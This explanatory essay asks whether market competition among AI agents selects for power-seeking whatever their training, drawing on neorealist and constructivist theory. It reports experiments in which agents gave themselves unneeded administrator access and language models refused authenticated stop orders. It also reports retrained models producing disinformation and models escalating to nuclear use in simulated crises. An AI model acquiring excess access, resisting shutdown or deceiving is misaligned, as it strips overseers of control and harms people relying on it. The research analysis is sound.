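# Whether competition between deployed AI systems selects for power-seeking regardless of how they were trained

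## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The structural claim holds that when AI systems compete with one another, the conditions of the competition, and not the values that developers trained into the systems, determine whether they seek power. These systems are mostly AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for someone, such as buying supplies, writing software or negotiating contracts, with little human oversight. If the claim is true, a developer cannot prevent power-seeking by making each model honest and restrained before release, because competition will bring it back. If it is false, good training can do a lot to prevent power-seeking even in a harsh market.

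Suppose that six retailers each leave their purchasing to an AI agent. At the end of each quarter, the retailer whose agent earned least replaces it with a copy of the agent that earned most. Nobody has asked any of the agents to gather power, but one tends to sign exclusive contracts for far more of a supplier's output than its store can sell, which leaves the other five retailers short. It earns the most, and after two years all six retailers use it. According to the structural claim, something like this would happen whatever the six agents were like at the start.

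Companies already do much of what this case describes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes a service through which companies give an agent a budget and rules for choosing software. The quarterly replacement is the invented part, and it makes the market a competitive deployment environment, in which agents with different principals (the people or organisations they act for) compete for limited rewards that affect whether the agents stay in use.

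Most such agents run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large number of examples. Developers build one in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains it further on selected examples, or with rewards for good answers, and changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Trained values such as honesty, restraint and obedience to instructions come largely from fine-tuning. The firm that runs the agent adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every task, and scaffolding, the software that lets the model plan and use tools. A firm can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without changing the weights, so two agents that share a model may behave differently.

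### Three strengths of the claim

The claim comes in three strengths, and evidence for the weakest is easy to mistake for evidence for the strongest.

1. Competition makes power-seeking somewhat more likely.
2. Competition leads to power-seeking for most of the trained values an agent might have.
3. Competition leads to power-seeking for all of them.

Even a small effect of competition would make the weakest version of the claim true. It would be enough if one agent in a hundred sought power in a market with little competition and two in a hundred did so in a highly competitive one. Training could still matter far more than competition.

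The strongest version of the claim resembles an argument in international relations theory. Some realists hold that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements, leads very different states to seek power. They attribute this partly to the security dilemma, in which one state's defences make its neighbours less safe. Taken literally, the strongest version would be refuted by one set of trained values that kept an agent from seeking power under sustained competition. A defender can reply that such agents may exist but will not stay in use. This is a fair reply, but it changes a claim about individual agents into one about populations. The claim could then be true even if some agents never sought power, as long as those still in use after enough rounds of competition did.

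The middle version is probably the most useful for policy but also the vaguest. "Most trained values" could mean most of the values anyone could write down, or most of those that developers try to instil. A retailer choosing between available AI products has reason to care only about the second group.

### How competition could act on the agents

Selection works by replacement. The six retailers kept some agents and dropped others, without altering any of them. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models this process with AI farmers who grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and the expansion of their own farms. When a farm dies, each surviving farmer's chance of taking it over is proportional to what that farmer put into expansion. If two farmers make the same amount of beer and one gives half of it to humans, the one that keeps everything is twice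 as likely to get the vacant farm. Sharing with humans therefore declines even though no farmer decides to share less, but Chassang also found that farmers can slow the decline by refusing to trade with partners who do not share. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses the same mechanism to argue more broadly that selection will favour selfish systems.

However, selection requires variation. If all six retailers had started with the same model and system prompt, there would have been nothing to select between. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think it likely that many agents will run on a small number of similar models. Most of the variation would then be in prompts and scaffolding.

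Retraining on competitive feedback changes the agent itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the messages that won. In most cases, the trained models won more often than the originals. A firm can do something similar without changing the weights, by rewriting the system prompt after every lost contract. Chassang's farmers also revise their own written principles after each round in light of the results. Those simulations therefore involve both selection and revision, so we cannot attribute the whole decline in sharing to selection.

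An agent can also respond to incentives without itself changing, behaving differently when it has rivals and the stakes are high. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that power-seeking in practice comes from the interaction of an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances. For example, few people think it worthwhile to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish selection pressures from competitive pressures, since competition can exist even where nothing can adapt.

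A firm that stored a copy of every agent it deployed could tell these routes apart. If the cause was selection, the stored copy of the winning agent behaves the same as the one in use today, and only the number of firms running it has changed. If the cause was retraining, the stored copy and today's agent behave differently in the same test, even with no rivals present. If the agent was responding to incentives, the old and new copies match in every test, but both behave differently when rivals are present. That difference appears in the first round and disappears when the rivals are removed.

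The last pattern is the easiest to overinterpret. A model's response to rivals depends partly on its training, so a single model that grabs resources under competitive pressure is weak evidence that a model with other values would do the same.

### What counts as power-seeking

An agent seeks power when it acquires or keeps resources, access, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what its assigned task needs. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measure power-seeking using nearly the same definition. They put language models in charge of a Linux computer, specify the minimum permissions and resources that each task requires, and count whatever an agent takes beyond that. For example, one task is to set up remote login so that it accepts only cryptographic keys. An agent that also adds its own key to the administrator's account has given itself a way to log back in that the task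 doesn't require.

The definition does not depend on what an agent wants, or on whether it wants anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a supply-chain management system that may gather resources and keep its options open just because doing so is effective. Carlsmith's definition is narrower, covering active efforts to gain or keep power in ways designers did not intend, where the cause is a problem with the system's objectives. It suits an inquiry into faulty objectives but is poorly suited to testing the structural claim, because it excludes power-seeking that has any other cause.

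Measuring power-seeking by whether a system acquires more than its task requires works poorly when the task is broad. Excess is easy to see when a retailer asks a system to buy four hundred toasters. But if the instruction is to dominate the toaster market, almost any acquisition serves the task and so doesn't count as power-seeking, even though the effect on everyone else is the same. Experiments with broad goals therefore tend to miss power-seeking that narrower goals would make visible.

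Resistance to being stopped is another behaviour that is hard to classify. Azarm and colleagues sent their agents an emergency message, with the correct security code, telling them to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these messages as attempted trickery, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. They scored the refusals on a separate scale and left them out of their power-seeking totals. An agent that really believes the message is forged is arguably being careful, but it still keeps running after someone with authority has told it to stop. A stricter standard would count at least some of these refusals as power-seeking.

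The same experiments also show several other behaviours that are easy to confuse with power-seeking, most commonly deception. An agent that lies about a product to sell it gains a sale but no lasting control. The misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour that El and Zou found in their retrained models were of this sort. Power-seeking can also be open. When Claude Opus 4.6 faced termination for a low score in the SysAdmin tests, it often went back to repair earlier failed tasks, and it wrote down that it was doing so to get above the threshold.

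Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete, for example to keep prices up. It may enrich all of them without giving any of them more control. Making a profit is usually just the agent's task. In the negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, an agent that won a larger share of the gains for its side was doing its job. The agent in the opening example went beyond its job only when it tied up stock that its store could not sell. Misbehaviour need not involve power either. Carlsmith imagines a system running an electricity grid that wrongly cuts off one town during storms, which does harm but gains the system nothing. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

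People also hand authority to agents willingly. According to 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, which sells purchasing agents, says that clients begin by approving every step and later let the agents negotiate alone, first over thousands of dollars and then over tens or hundreds of thousands. Keil has a product to sell, but the pattern is plausible, and it could leave agents with a great deal of power that none of them sought. An agent that inflated its record to get a higher spending limit, however, would be seeking power. A person who used an agent to gain power would be a separate case, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats as a form of misuse.

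Two distinctions from the philosophical literature also affect what an experiment can show. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates seeking power for oneself from seeking to disempower others. The two overlap more when agents compete for the same scarce goods. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the step from instrumental convergence, the thesis that power would be useful to agents with very different goals, to the conclusion that such agents would pursue power.

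### Comparisons that would test the claim

Three comparisons can separate the effect of the environment from the effect of the model.

| Comparison | Result for the claim | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different models under the same rules | Models with very different trained values seek power to much the same degree | Some models hold back where others do not |
| The same model under different rules | Power-seeking rises as competition sharpens and falls as it eases | The rate hardly moves |
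| The same starting population with and without selection | Power-seekers spread only where success decides which agents get copied | The mix stays the same, or power-seekers die out |

The most direct test of the strongest version of the claim is to put different models under the same rules. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) did this in simulated nuclear crises. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a nuclear demonstration by the fifth turn, while GPT-5.2, playing against itself, went forty turns without going past nuclear signalling. This appears to count against the structural claim, but the models also faced different opponents, and opponents are part of an agent's environment. A cleaner test would give every model the same opponent.

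Models from leading developers might behave alike because of their training, since these developers use similar data and aim at similar values. Agreement between models is therefore strong evidence about the effect of competition only if the experimenters deliberately chose or trained models whose values differ.

If the rules change while the model stays the same, the model cannot explain a difference in behaviour. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to structural features taken from international relations theory. SysAdmin includes a simple version. Azarm and colleagues ran seven models with and without a threat of termination for failing too many tasks, and with and without a notice that someone would review their approach for shortcuts, using 700 tasks in each of the four conditions. An automated judge flagged power-seeking in 2.00 per cent of tasks with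 neither, 1.00 per cent with the threat alone, and 2.14 per cent with the notice, whether or not the threat was present. These rates reflect very few cases, with fourteen flagged tasks in the first condition and seven in the second. Rates varied more between models, from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro after correction against human judgements, though Azarm and colleagues attribute part of the Gemini figure to hallucination. On this evidence, the model mattered more than the pressure. But the pressure came from a test score, and there was no rival to beat or take anything from, so the experiment is better evidence about threats than about competition.

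Any figure for how much of the outcome is due to the environment should also be treated with caution, because it depends on how far the experimenters varied each setting. Under a common prompt, Liang and Xu found that buyers running on OpenAI's models took 40 per cent of the gains on average when they bargained with copies of themselves, those on Google's models 50 per cent and those on Alibaba's 70 per cent. Yet one setting in the prompt, how patient each side was, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that their design produced. Both findings can be right, because patience would have looked less important if the experimenters had varied it over a narrower range.

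A test of selection needs a control group. Experimenters would start two identical populations of agents and replace a few members of each at regular intervals. The replacements would be copies of the top earners in one population and copies of randomly chosen agents in the other. If power-seekers spread only when top earners are copied, selection is responsible. If this happens from many different starting mixtures, the stronger versions of the claim gain support. The outcome will also depend on who chooses which agents to copy. Retailers who read the contracts before they switch agents can pass over one that hoards, and an agent may then lose its place by seeking power.

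None of these comparisons can test the strongest version of the claim alone, because each holds constant a factor that the claim allows to vary. A better test would run many models with different trained values at several levels of competition. If the environment overrides training, the models should differ widely in how much power they seek when competition is mild and become more alike as it becomes severe. If every model seeks more power under competition but the gaps between them stay as wide, that would rule out all but the weakest version.

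## Why neorealists say that competing states must seek power

Neorealism is a school of international relations theory that explains the behavior of states mainly by the system they belong to, rather than by their leaders, ideologies or forms of government. It is the most developed argument with the same form as the structural claim, with states in place of AI agents and domestic institutions in place of trained values. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had blamed power politics on human nature, especially a lust for power. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz dropped that assumption in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the school's founding book. He wanted to show that states would compete in much the same way whoever governed them.

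### Waltz's theory

Neorealism starts from anarchy, in which a state under attack can rely on nobody to rescue it. Each state must therefore look after its own security, a condition Waltz calls self-help. Self-help leads states to perform much the same functions. A bakery can leave its defence to the police and concentrate on bread, but a state that did the same would be vulnerable to whoever supplied its army. Because states are alike in this way, international systems differ mainly in how capabilities are distributed, which in practice means how many great powers there are. Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that competition among three or more great powers is more complicated than competition between two, because each has to estimate the strength of more rivals and of the coalitions they might form.

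Structure then affects states through competition, which eliminates those that neglect their security or at least lowers their rank, and through socialisation, which leads the others to imitate whoever is doing well. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces this reasoning to economists of the 1950s, who faced a similar problem. Their theory assumed that firms maximised profits, but evidence had accumulated that managers did not make the necessary calculations and often could not. Armen Alchian and others replied that the market would favour firms that happened to behave profitably, since these would survive and grow. Stephen Enke compared successful entrepreneurs to houseflies that happen to be indoors on a cold night and are no cleverer than the flies dying outside.

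This kind of reasoning applies to populations. Alchian warned that it could not predict which firms would survive, and Waltz likewise denied that his theory could predict any one state's foreign policy. A reckless or idealistic state does not refute the theory as long as such states tend to lose ground. Defenders of the structural claim about AI argue the same way when they say that restrained agents may exist but will not stay in use.

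Waltz also doubted that better states would make a peaceful system. Many political scientists hold that democracies do not fight one another. Waltz accepted that they rarely do, but replied that even if every state became democratic, the system would still be anarchic and no state could be sure that a friend would remain one. Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, and Waltz thinks fear of Germany did more to stop them than their shared form of government. He concluded that "the internal excellence of states is a brittle basis of peace", and a believer in the structural claim would say much the same of an AI agent's training. Waltz's argument warns against relying on internal qualities, but it does not show that they make no difference.

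### Mearsheimer's case for maximising power

John Mearsheimer goes further than Waltz. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the main statement of offensive realism, Mearsheimer argues that great powers try to get as much power as they can. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, sets out the five assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The international system is anarchic.
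2. Great powers have some capacity to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of states, because a state that does not survive cannot pursue any other.
5. States are rational, in the sense that they understand their situation and think about both the short and the long term.

States seek power under these assumptions only because it is the best means to survival, not because they are assumed to desire it. In his lecture *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) recalls that American intelligence officers could count Soviet missiles and armoured divisions but never agreed on Soviet intentions, which are in people's heads and can change overnight. A cautious state therefore assumes the worst, or considers only what its rivals could do. Since nobody will come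 to its aid, it is safest when no neighbour could defeat it, and the surest way to achieve that is to dominate its region, as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere. Oceans make it impractical to dominate the whole world, so great powers settle for dominating their own regions and try to stop other states from dominating theirs.

The neorealist argument depends heavily on how broadly one defines survival. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) says a state survives if it keeps its territory, population and resources and continues to run its own affairs. Under this definition, almost any gain in strength can pass for self-defence, so power-seeking is as hard to measure in states as in an AI agent told to dominate a market. A state has no assigned task, and on Mearsheimer's view no amount of power short of regional hegemony exceeds what it needs to survive.

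Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, applies the theory to great-power competition over the past 226 years. The article's central thesis, as quoted in a summary by India's World, is that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". Mearsheimer finds security competition in every period, but some periods were much more violent than others. The great powers fought nine wars among themselves between 1800 and 1945, while the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War. Anarchy was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why the level of violence changed.

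The most revealing period for the structural claim is 1992 to 2016, when the United States was the only great power. Washington tried to spread liberal democracy and helped China grow rich, expecting it to become liberal too. China became a great power without becoming liberal, and intense competition returned. This could be read as a case of values guiding a state only while it faces little competitive pressure, as the stronger versions of the structural claim predict. But liberal ideals also led the strongest state to build up its chief competitor for about 25 years, which is a large exception for neorealists to treat as a mistake.

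Mearsheimer accepts that the theory has exceptions. In the Athens lecture, he says that *The Israel Lobby and US Foreign Policy*, which he wrote with Stephen Walt, contradicts it because the book attributes American policy to domestic politics. India's World reports that he also treats Russia's present alignment with China as an anomaly. So even a very uncompromising neorealist defends something like the middle version of the claim, that competition produces power-seeking in most cases.

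Waltz and Mearsheimer also give different mechanisms. Waltz relies on competition, which is a form of selection, and on socialisation, which resembles a firm rewriting its agent's instructions to copy a successful rival. Mearsheimer's states respond to incentives, and would do so even if no state ever died. Evidence that states rarely die therefore weakens Waltz's argument but not Mearsheimer's, while evidence that leaders are irrational weakens Mearsheimer's but not Waltz's.

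### Whether more power makes a state safer

Defensive realists, among whom scholars now usually count Waltz, accept anarchy and self-help but think the system rewards states for seeking security and punishes them for seeking much more power than security requires. A state that grows too strong frightens others into arming and allying against it. Slenzok points out that four of the five bids for regional hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses ended in disaster: those of Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were unusually weak.

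Even if hegemony is the safest position for a state, trying to achieve it may be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great power has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next fifty years if it stays as it is, 99 per cent if it becomes a hegemon, and 50 per cent if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is 20 per cent, trying gives it about a 60 per cent chance of survival. A state that cared only about survival should try only if its chance of success were above about 82 per cent.

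Five cases are too few to establish a success rate, and Mearsheimer considers even the German and Japanese bids reasonable gambles at the time. Rendall calls this preposterous in Hitler's case. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praises offensive realism as a major theoretical advance but finds its pessimism not fully justified. On the record so far, defensive realists seem to have the stronger argument about what is prudent, though that doesn't settle what states will do.

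The disagreement may be partly about timing. Rendall suggests that extreme nationalism increased German and Japanese influence in the 1930s and then led both countries to encirclement and defeat, so each school is right about a different period. The same would apply to AI agents. Retailers that switch agents every quarter could reward a hoarder long before its suppliers and rivals had time to combine against it.

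### The security dilemma in numbers

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) lists four conditions for a security dilemma that realists generally agree on: anarchy, offensive capabilities, a desire to survive and uncertainty about others' intentions. The conditions do not include aggression. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates part of the problem with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. They all prefer venison, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too.

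Suppose two states each choose between restraint and arming, without knowing what the other will do. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each. Arming against a restrained rival is worth 3, mutual arming 2, and restraint against an armed rival 0. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3.

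A state that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome should therefore still arm if it thinks its rival is only 60 per cent likely to hold back, because arming then has an expected payoff of 2.6 and restraint 2.4. If the rival reasons the same way, both arm and each gets 2 instead of the 4 that mutual restraint would have given them. Voicing the suspicion makes this outcome more likely, because it gives the rival a reason to expect arming. Constructivists such as Alexander Wendt would add that *p*, the estimated probability that the rival holds back, depends on how the two states have come to regard each other, which anarchy alone does not determine.

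If the value of arming against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, arming is the better choice whatever *p* is. It yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which trust doesn't help if the two sides meet only once. They can cooperate again if they meet repeatedly. If each state restrains itself until the other arms and then arms for good, the first to arm gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. Restraint is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three.

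Jervis argues that changes in any of the four payoffs can make cooperation easier or harder. The effect on the first game is easy to work out:

| Change to the first game | Restraint pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Restraint against an armed rival is worth 1 instead of 0 | 1/2 |
| Restraint against an armed rival is worth −4 instead of 0 | 6/7 |
| Mutual arming is worth 1 instead of 2 | 1/2 |
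| Mutual restraint is worth 6 instead of 4 | 2/5 |
| Arming against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3 | No value is high enough |

Jervis thinks fear of exploitation, the payoff of 0, drives the dilemma most strongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island and could wait to see what an aggressor intended. Austria lived under the same anarchy but had strong powers on every side, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs before trouble spread. Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that such differences matter less than Jervis thinks, and that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete. If Jervis is right, whoever runs a marketplace for AI agents could reduce the pressure on them without changing the agents, for example by compensating those that a trading partner cheats.

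The payoffs in a security dilemma also depend on who writes them down. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that ranked the possible outcomes of railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but left out the possibility that neither would build. Researchers who have language models play security dilemmas run the same risk of leaving out an option, since they decide which options the players see.

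### Whether states face strong selection

Selection can shape states only if enough of them fail. One of the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection is that some members of a population leave more successors than others, and modern states meet this condition poorly. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), observes that about half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that such deaths have become rare since 1945. The deaths also clustered around the Franco-Prussian War and the world wars, and Rendall cites an argument that geography often decided which states died. Germany overran Belgium and Norway but spared Switzerland and Sweden, which is hard to attribute to better Swiss and Swedish diplomacy. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while stronger states collapsed.

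Waltz argued that competition can select among states even when few of them die, just as fortunes rise and fall in an industry of a few giant firms where bankruptcies are rare. The fittest states are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply, but one that changes the theory. If states compete for a place at the top, the system selects for influence, which doesn't always bring security. Sweden stopped competing and had three centuries of relative calm, while Prussia kept competing and came to lead a united Germany that twice tried to dominate Europe and was then partitioned. Rendall compares the great powers to gamblers at a casino's top tables, where nobody gets a seat without betting heavily. They don't have to want influence for its own sake, as long as their ideologies and institutions make them act as if they did.

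This version of neorealism is probably the most useful for thinking about AI agents. It would predict power-seeking among the few most widely used systems, while restrained systems survived in smaller niches. That is a weaker prediction than that restrained agents would disappear, but it might be just as worrying if those few systems handled most of the world's business.

Political scientists have also simulated this competition on computers. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll, in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), and Lars-Erik Cederman, in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), modelled territorial states that fight their neighbours and take land from those they defeat. Cederman mixed predatory states with states that fight only in defence, and his simulations could end with one dominant power or several. Defeated states can disappear in simulations of this kind, so the models build in a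 harsh selection that real states seldom face. They can help show what strong selection would do, but they aren't evidence that selection among states is strong.

Rendall also charges neorealists with confusing selection between states with selection within them. Waltz argued that hardy political survivors such as Saddam Hussein would not commit suicide by using nuclear weapons. But leaders stay in office by satisfying supporters at home, and if those supporters demand a risky policy, the leader who survives will be one who adopts it. Selection at home can also favour caution. Voters who pay for wars tend to reward politicians who avoid them, so democracies pass up some wars that would have increased their influence. They have not lost out as a result, and Rendall thinks their greater productivity made up for their weaker efforts to expand. Similarly, firms run by their own workers depart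 from maximising profit, yet the evidence Rendall cites suggests that they fail no more often than conventional firms.

AI agents also face selection at two levels. Retailers compete for customers, and agents compete for retailers' approval. An agent that hoards stock might help its retailer beat rivals but still be dismissed if the owner dislikes the risk. An agent that hides its failures might stay in use while its retailer loses customers.

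### How far AI agents resemble states

Agents that compete in ordinary markets are not in anarchy, because if one breaks a contract, the other side can sue its owner, and the owner can switch it off. Mearsheimer argues that authorities inside a state greatly reduce the threat of violence, so politics there is mainly a contest over who controls the institutions that write the rules. By analogy, agents in a well-policed market might put less effort into hoarding money and computing resources and more into influencing the marketplace operator, the auditor or the manager who decides which agent to keep. That would still be power-seeking, but an experiment that measured only resources would miss it.

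However, the law is easier to enforce against some agents than others. A court can do little about an agent whose owner nobody can identify, or one that completes thousands of deals before anyone reads the first. An agent run by criminals is even closer to the position of a state, which has no higher authority to enforce its agreements. A military system may be closest of all, because it acts for a state.

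Agents differ just as widely in their ability to attack. A purchasing agent can leave a rival short of stock but cannot destroy the rival, which in Jervis's terms means the rival loses little by being exploited. An agent that can break into a competitor's computers poses a threat closer to that of an armed neighbouring state.

An AI agent's intentions are in one respect easier to discover than a state's, because a developer can test a copy of the agent in a thousand situations and nobody can do that with a foreign government. But rivals usually have no access to the copy or to the system prompt. An agent that has dealt fairly for a year may also have different instructions tomorrow, much as a new government may abandon its predecessor's promises.

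The comparison between states and AI agents is weakest on survival. States can hardly be indifferent to their own destruction, but an agent need not care whether it stays in use, and replacement is less final when its owner can store a copy. In the SysAdmin tests, a threat of termination did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking. However, the firm that runs an agent wants to survive and may instruct the agent accordingly. Selection could also favor agents that behave as if they wanted to survive, whether or not they want anything.

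Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational, which includes being able to plan for the distant future. AI agents vary widely in this ability. Clarkson draws on Rousseau to argue that anarchy does not produce competition for power among actors with no sense of time, because they cannot worry about what others will do later. An agent that makes one purchase and keeps no memory of it has little use for a reserve of money or influence compared with an agent that manages a budget for years.

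Waltz's theory fits AI agents better than states in one way. A firm can replace an agent in an afternoon and copy a successful one exactly, whereas states seldom disappear and imitate each other slowly and imperfectly. Selection could therefore work much faster on agents. But people make most of the replacements, and they may select for obedience as well as profit.

One threat model in AI safety is called AI neorealism. It makes the nearly worst-case assumption that, of all the systems that would do equally well in training, developers end up with the one that would behave most dangerously. Its aim is to find strategies that most of the important decision-makers would themselves prefer to what would otherwise happen. Its caution about intentions is close to Mearsheimer's, and strategies that people would adopt voluntarily suit a world in which nobody can impose one. But neorealists start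 from ordinary motives and derive power-seeking from competition, whereas this threat model assumes that the trained system is dangerous. It would apply even to a single AI with no rivals, so it gives little support to the structural claim.

It does include one scenario that is a full security dilemma. Armed forces come to rely on AI systems, new technology favours the attacker, and the systems cannot make credible promises because their owners can still correct or overrule them. Each side then has a reason to strike first. Owners' control helps to keep agents in a commercial market out of anarchy, but it could make a truce between hostile armies harder to keep.

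## Constructivist objections and the neorealist replies

Constructivism is a school of international relations theory that explains states' behaviour mainly by the ideas they share about themselves and one another. Constructivists accept that states live in anarchy but deny that anarchy determines how they treat each other. The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the best-known version of this case in *Anarchy is What States Make of it* (1992). He agreed with Waltz that states were competing for their own security and disputed only the explanation. If Wendt is right, the absence of an enforcer is compatible with restraint as well as power-seeking, and neorealism gives the structural claim much less support.

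### Why anarchy may not be enough

Waltz described an international system by its anarchy and by how capabilities are distributed. Wendt objects that a state cannot work out whom to fear from these two facts alone. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) likewise argues that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

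A state's goals depend partly on its identity, by which Wendt means a fairly stable understanding of its own role, such as ally or leader of a bloc. States acquire these identities by dealing with one another. They therefore developed self-help through their own conduct, and might have developed something else under a different history.

To show how this could happen, Wendt imagines two actors, ego and alter, who have never met. Both want to survive and have some means of doing harm, but neither craves power. Ego makes the first gesture, perhaps by advancing or by laying down its arms. Alter cannot see ego's intention, so it judges by how the gesture looks and by what it would mean if alter made the same gesture itself. Alter responds, ego interprets the response, and each exchange adds to what they expect of each other. If ego keeps doing things that alter finds threatening, alter starts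 to treat ego as a threat, which gives ego a reason to treat alter as one. A run of reassuring gestures can produce trust in the same way.

Wendt compares this to a visit from another planet. If a thousand spaceships arrived and destroyed New York, we would conclude the visitors were hostile. If one ship arrived with what seemed to be a message of peace, we would probably try to reassure them in return. Before either event, we would be very alert but would have no basis for saying how likely an attack was.

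Wendt's ego and alter may have too few preconceptions to tell us much about real states. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* cites Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney's objection that Wendt neglects the motives actors bring to a first meeting. One side may already regard the other as a thing rather than a person. Wendt's later version allows for this, since ego and alter now arrive with provisional ideas about who they are. But interaction explains less of the outcome when those prior ideas explain more of it.

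Wendt also concedes that a single aggressive state can force all the others into power politics, because nobody guarantees their safety. How much damage it does depends on when it appears. If it appears just after first contact, every state has to defend itself alone. If it appears in a community whose members already treat an attack on one as an attack on all, the members may defeat it together and go on trusting each other. If it is too strong for them, the balance of power returns.

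### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt's 1999 book describes three cultures of anarchy. In a Hobbesian culture, states see each other as enemies who deny their right to exist and will use unlimited violence. Each state judges the others by the harm they could do and arms accordingly, so even a contented state must behave as if it wanted conquest. In a Lockean culture, states are rivals that may fight over a border but accept each other's sovereignty and do not try to destroy each other. In a Kantian culture, states are friends that settle their disputes without threatening force and defend one another against outsiders. For example, the United States does not consider sending troops when it quarrels with Canada over fishing.

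Wendt thinks the modern system has been mainly Lockean since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. A study by David Strang supports this view, finding that since 1415, states that European powers recognised as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than those they did not recognise. Monaco is weaker relative to its neighbours than the Aztec and Inca empires were, yet it flourishes. Neorealists could reply that strong states won recognition more easily, which may explain part of Strang's result but does not explain why Monaco flourishes.

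Wendt also argues that Waltz's own theory presupposes a Lockean culture. Waltz compares states to firms in a market, but firms compete under institutions that stop them from destroying one another by force.

States may follow the norms of any of these cultures because others force them to, because they benefit, or because they accept the norms as legitimate. A culture of enmity or friendship is hardest to change when states accept its norms as legitimate. Two states that define themselves by their hatred of each other will find it harder to stop being enemies than two that are merely afraid. Wendt's example of an attempt to escape enmity is Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, cut his forces unilaterally and treated the West as if it were already a partner. This approach works only if the other side reciprocates, since otherwise the state that moved first is left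 exposed.

Wendt accepts that selection has played a part. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and has about 200 today, and he thinks many of those that disappeared were probably bad at power politics. But now that states rarely die, he expects imitation and learning to matter more. Imitation depends on what people count as success, which can change, as it did when conquest went from bringing rulers glory to making their states pariahs. Companies that copy each other's AI agents could likewise come to judge success by something other than high earnings.

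### Forager bands and great powers

In *The Elements of the Structures of International Systems* (2012), Jack Donnelly attacks the role of anarchy by comparing the great powers with small bands of hunter-gatherers. The bands have no government above them and all perform much the same functions, so they fit Waltz's model of an anarchic system as well as the great powers do. Yet Donnelly argues that they do not face security dilemmas, wage war, form balances of power or worry about who gains more. If both systems are equally anarchic and only one shows these behaviors, something other than anarchy must be producing them.

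There are several possible explanations. Mobile foragers own little worth seizing, share much of their food and can often end a quarrel by moving away. Clarkson's reading of Rousseau suggests that contact matters too. Rousseau imagined natural humans who might meet only twice in their lives, and who began to fight only after floods or earthquakes pushed them together.

Anthropologists disagree about how peaceful foragers were, but Donnelly needs only one peaceful case to show that anarchy is not sufficient for power politics. The comparison is a weaker objection to Mearsheimer, who derives competition from five assumptions together, not from anarchy alone. A neorealist can say that the bands lack one of the other four, perhaps a serious capacity for attack. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that competition for power depends on conditions that can be absent. For AI agents, it might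 depend on whether an agent can leave a bad partner and whether its gains in one quarter give it an advantage in the next.

### The neorealist replies

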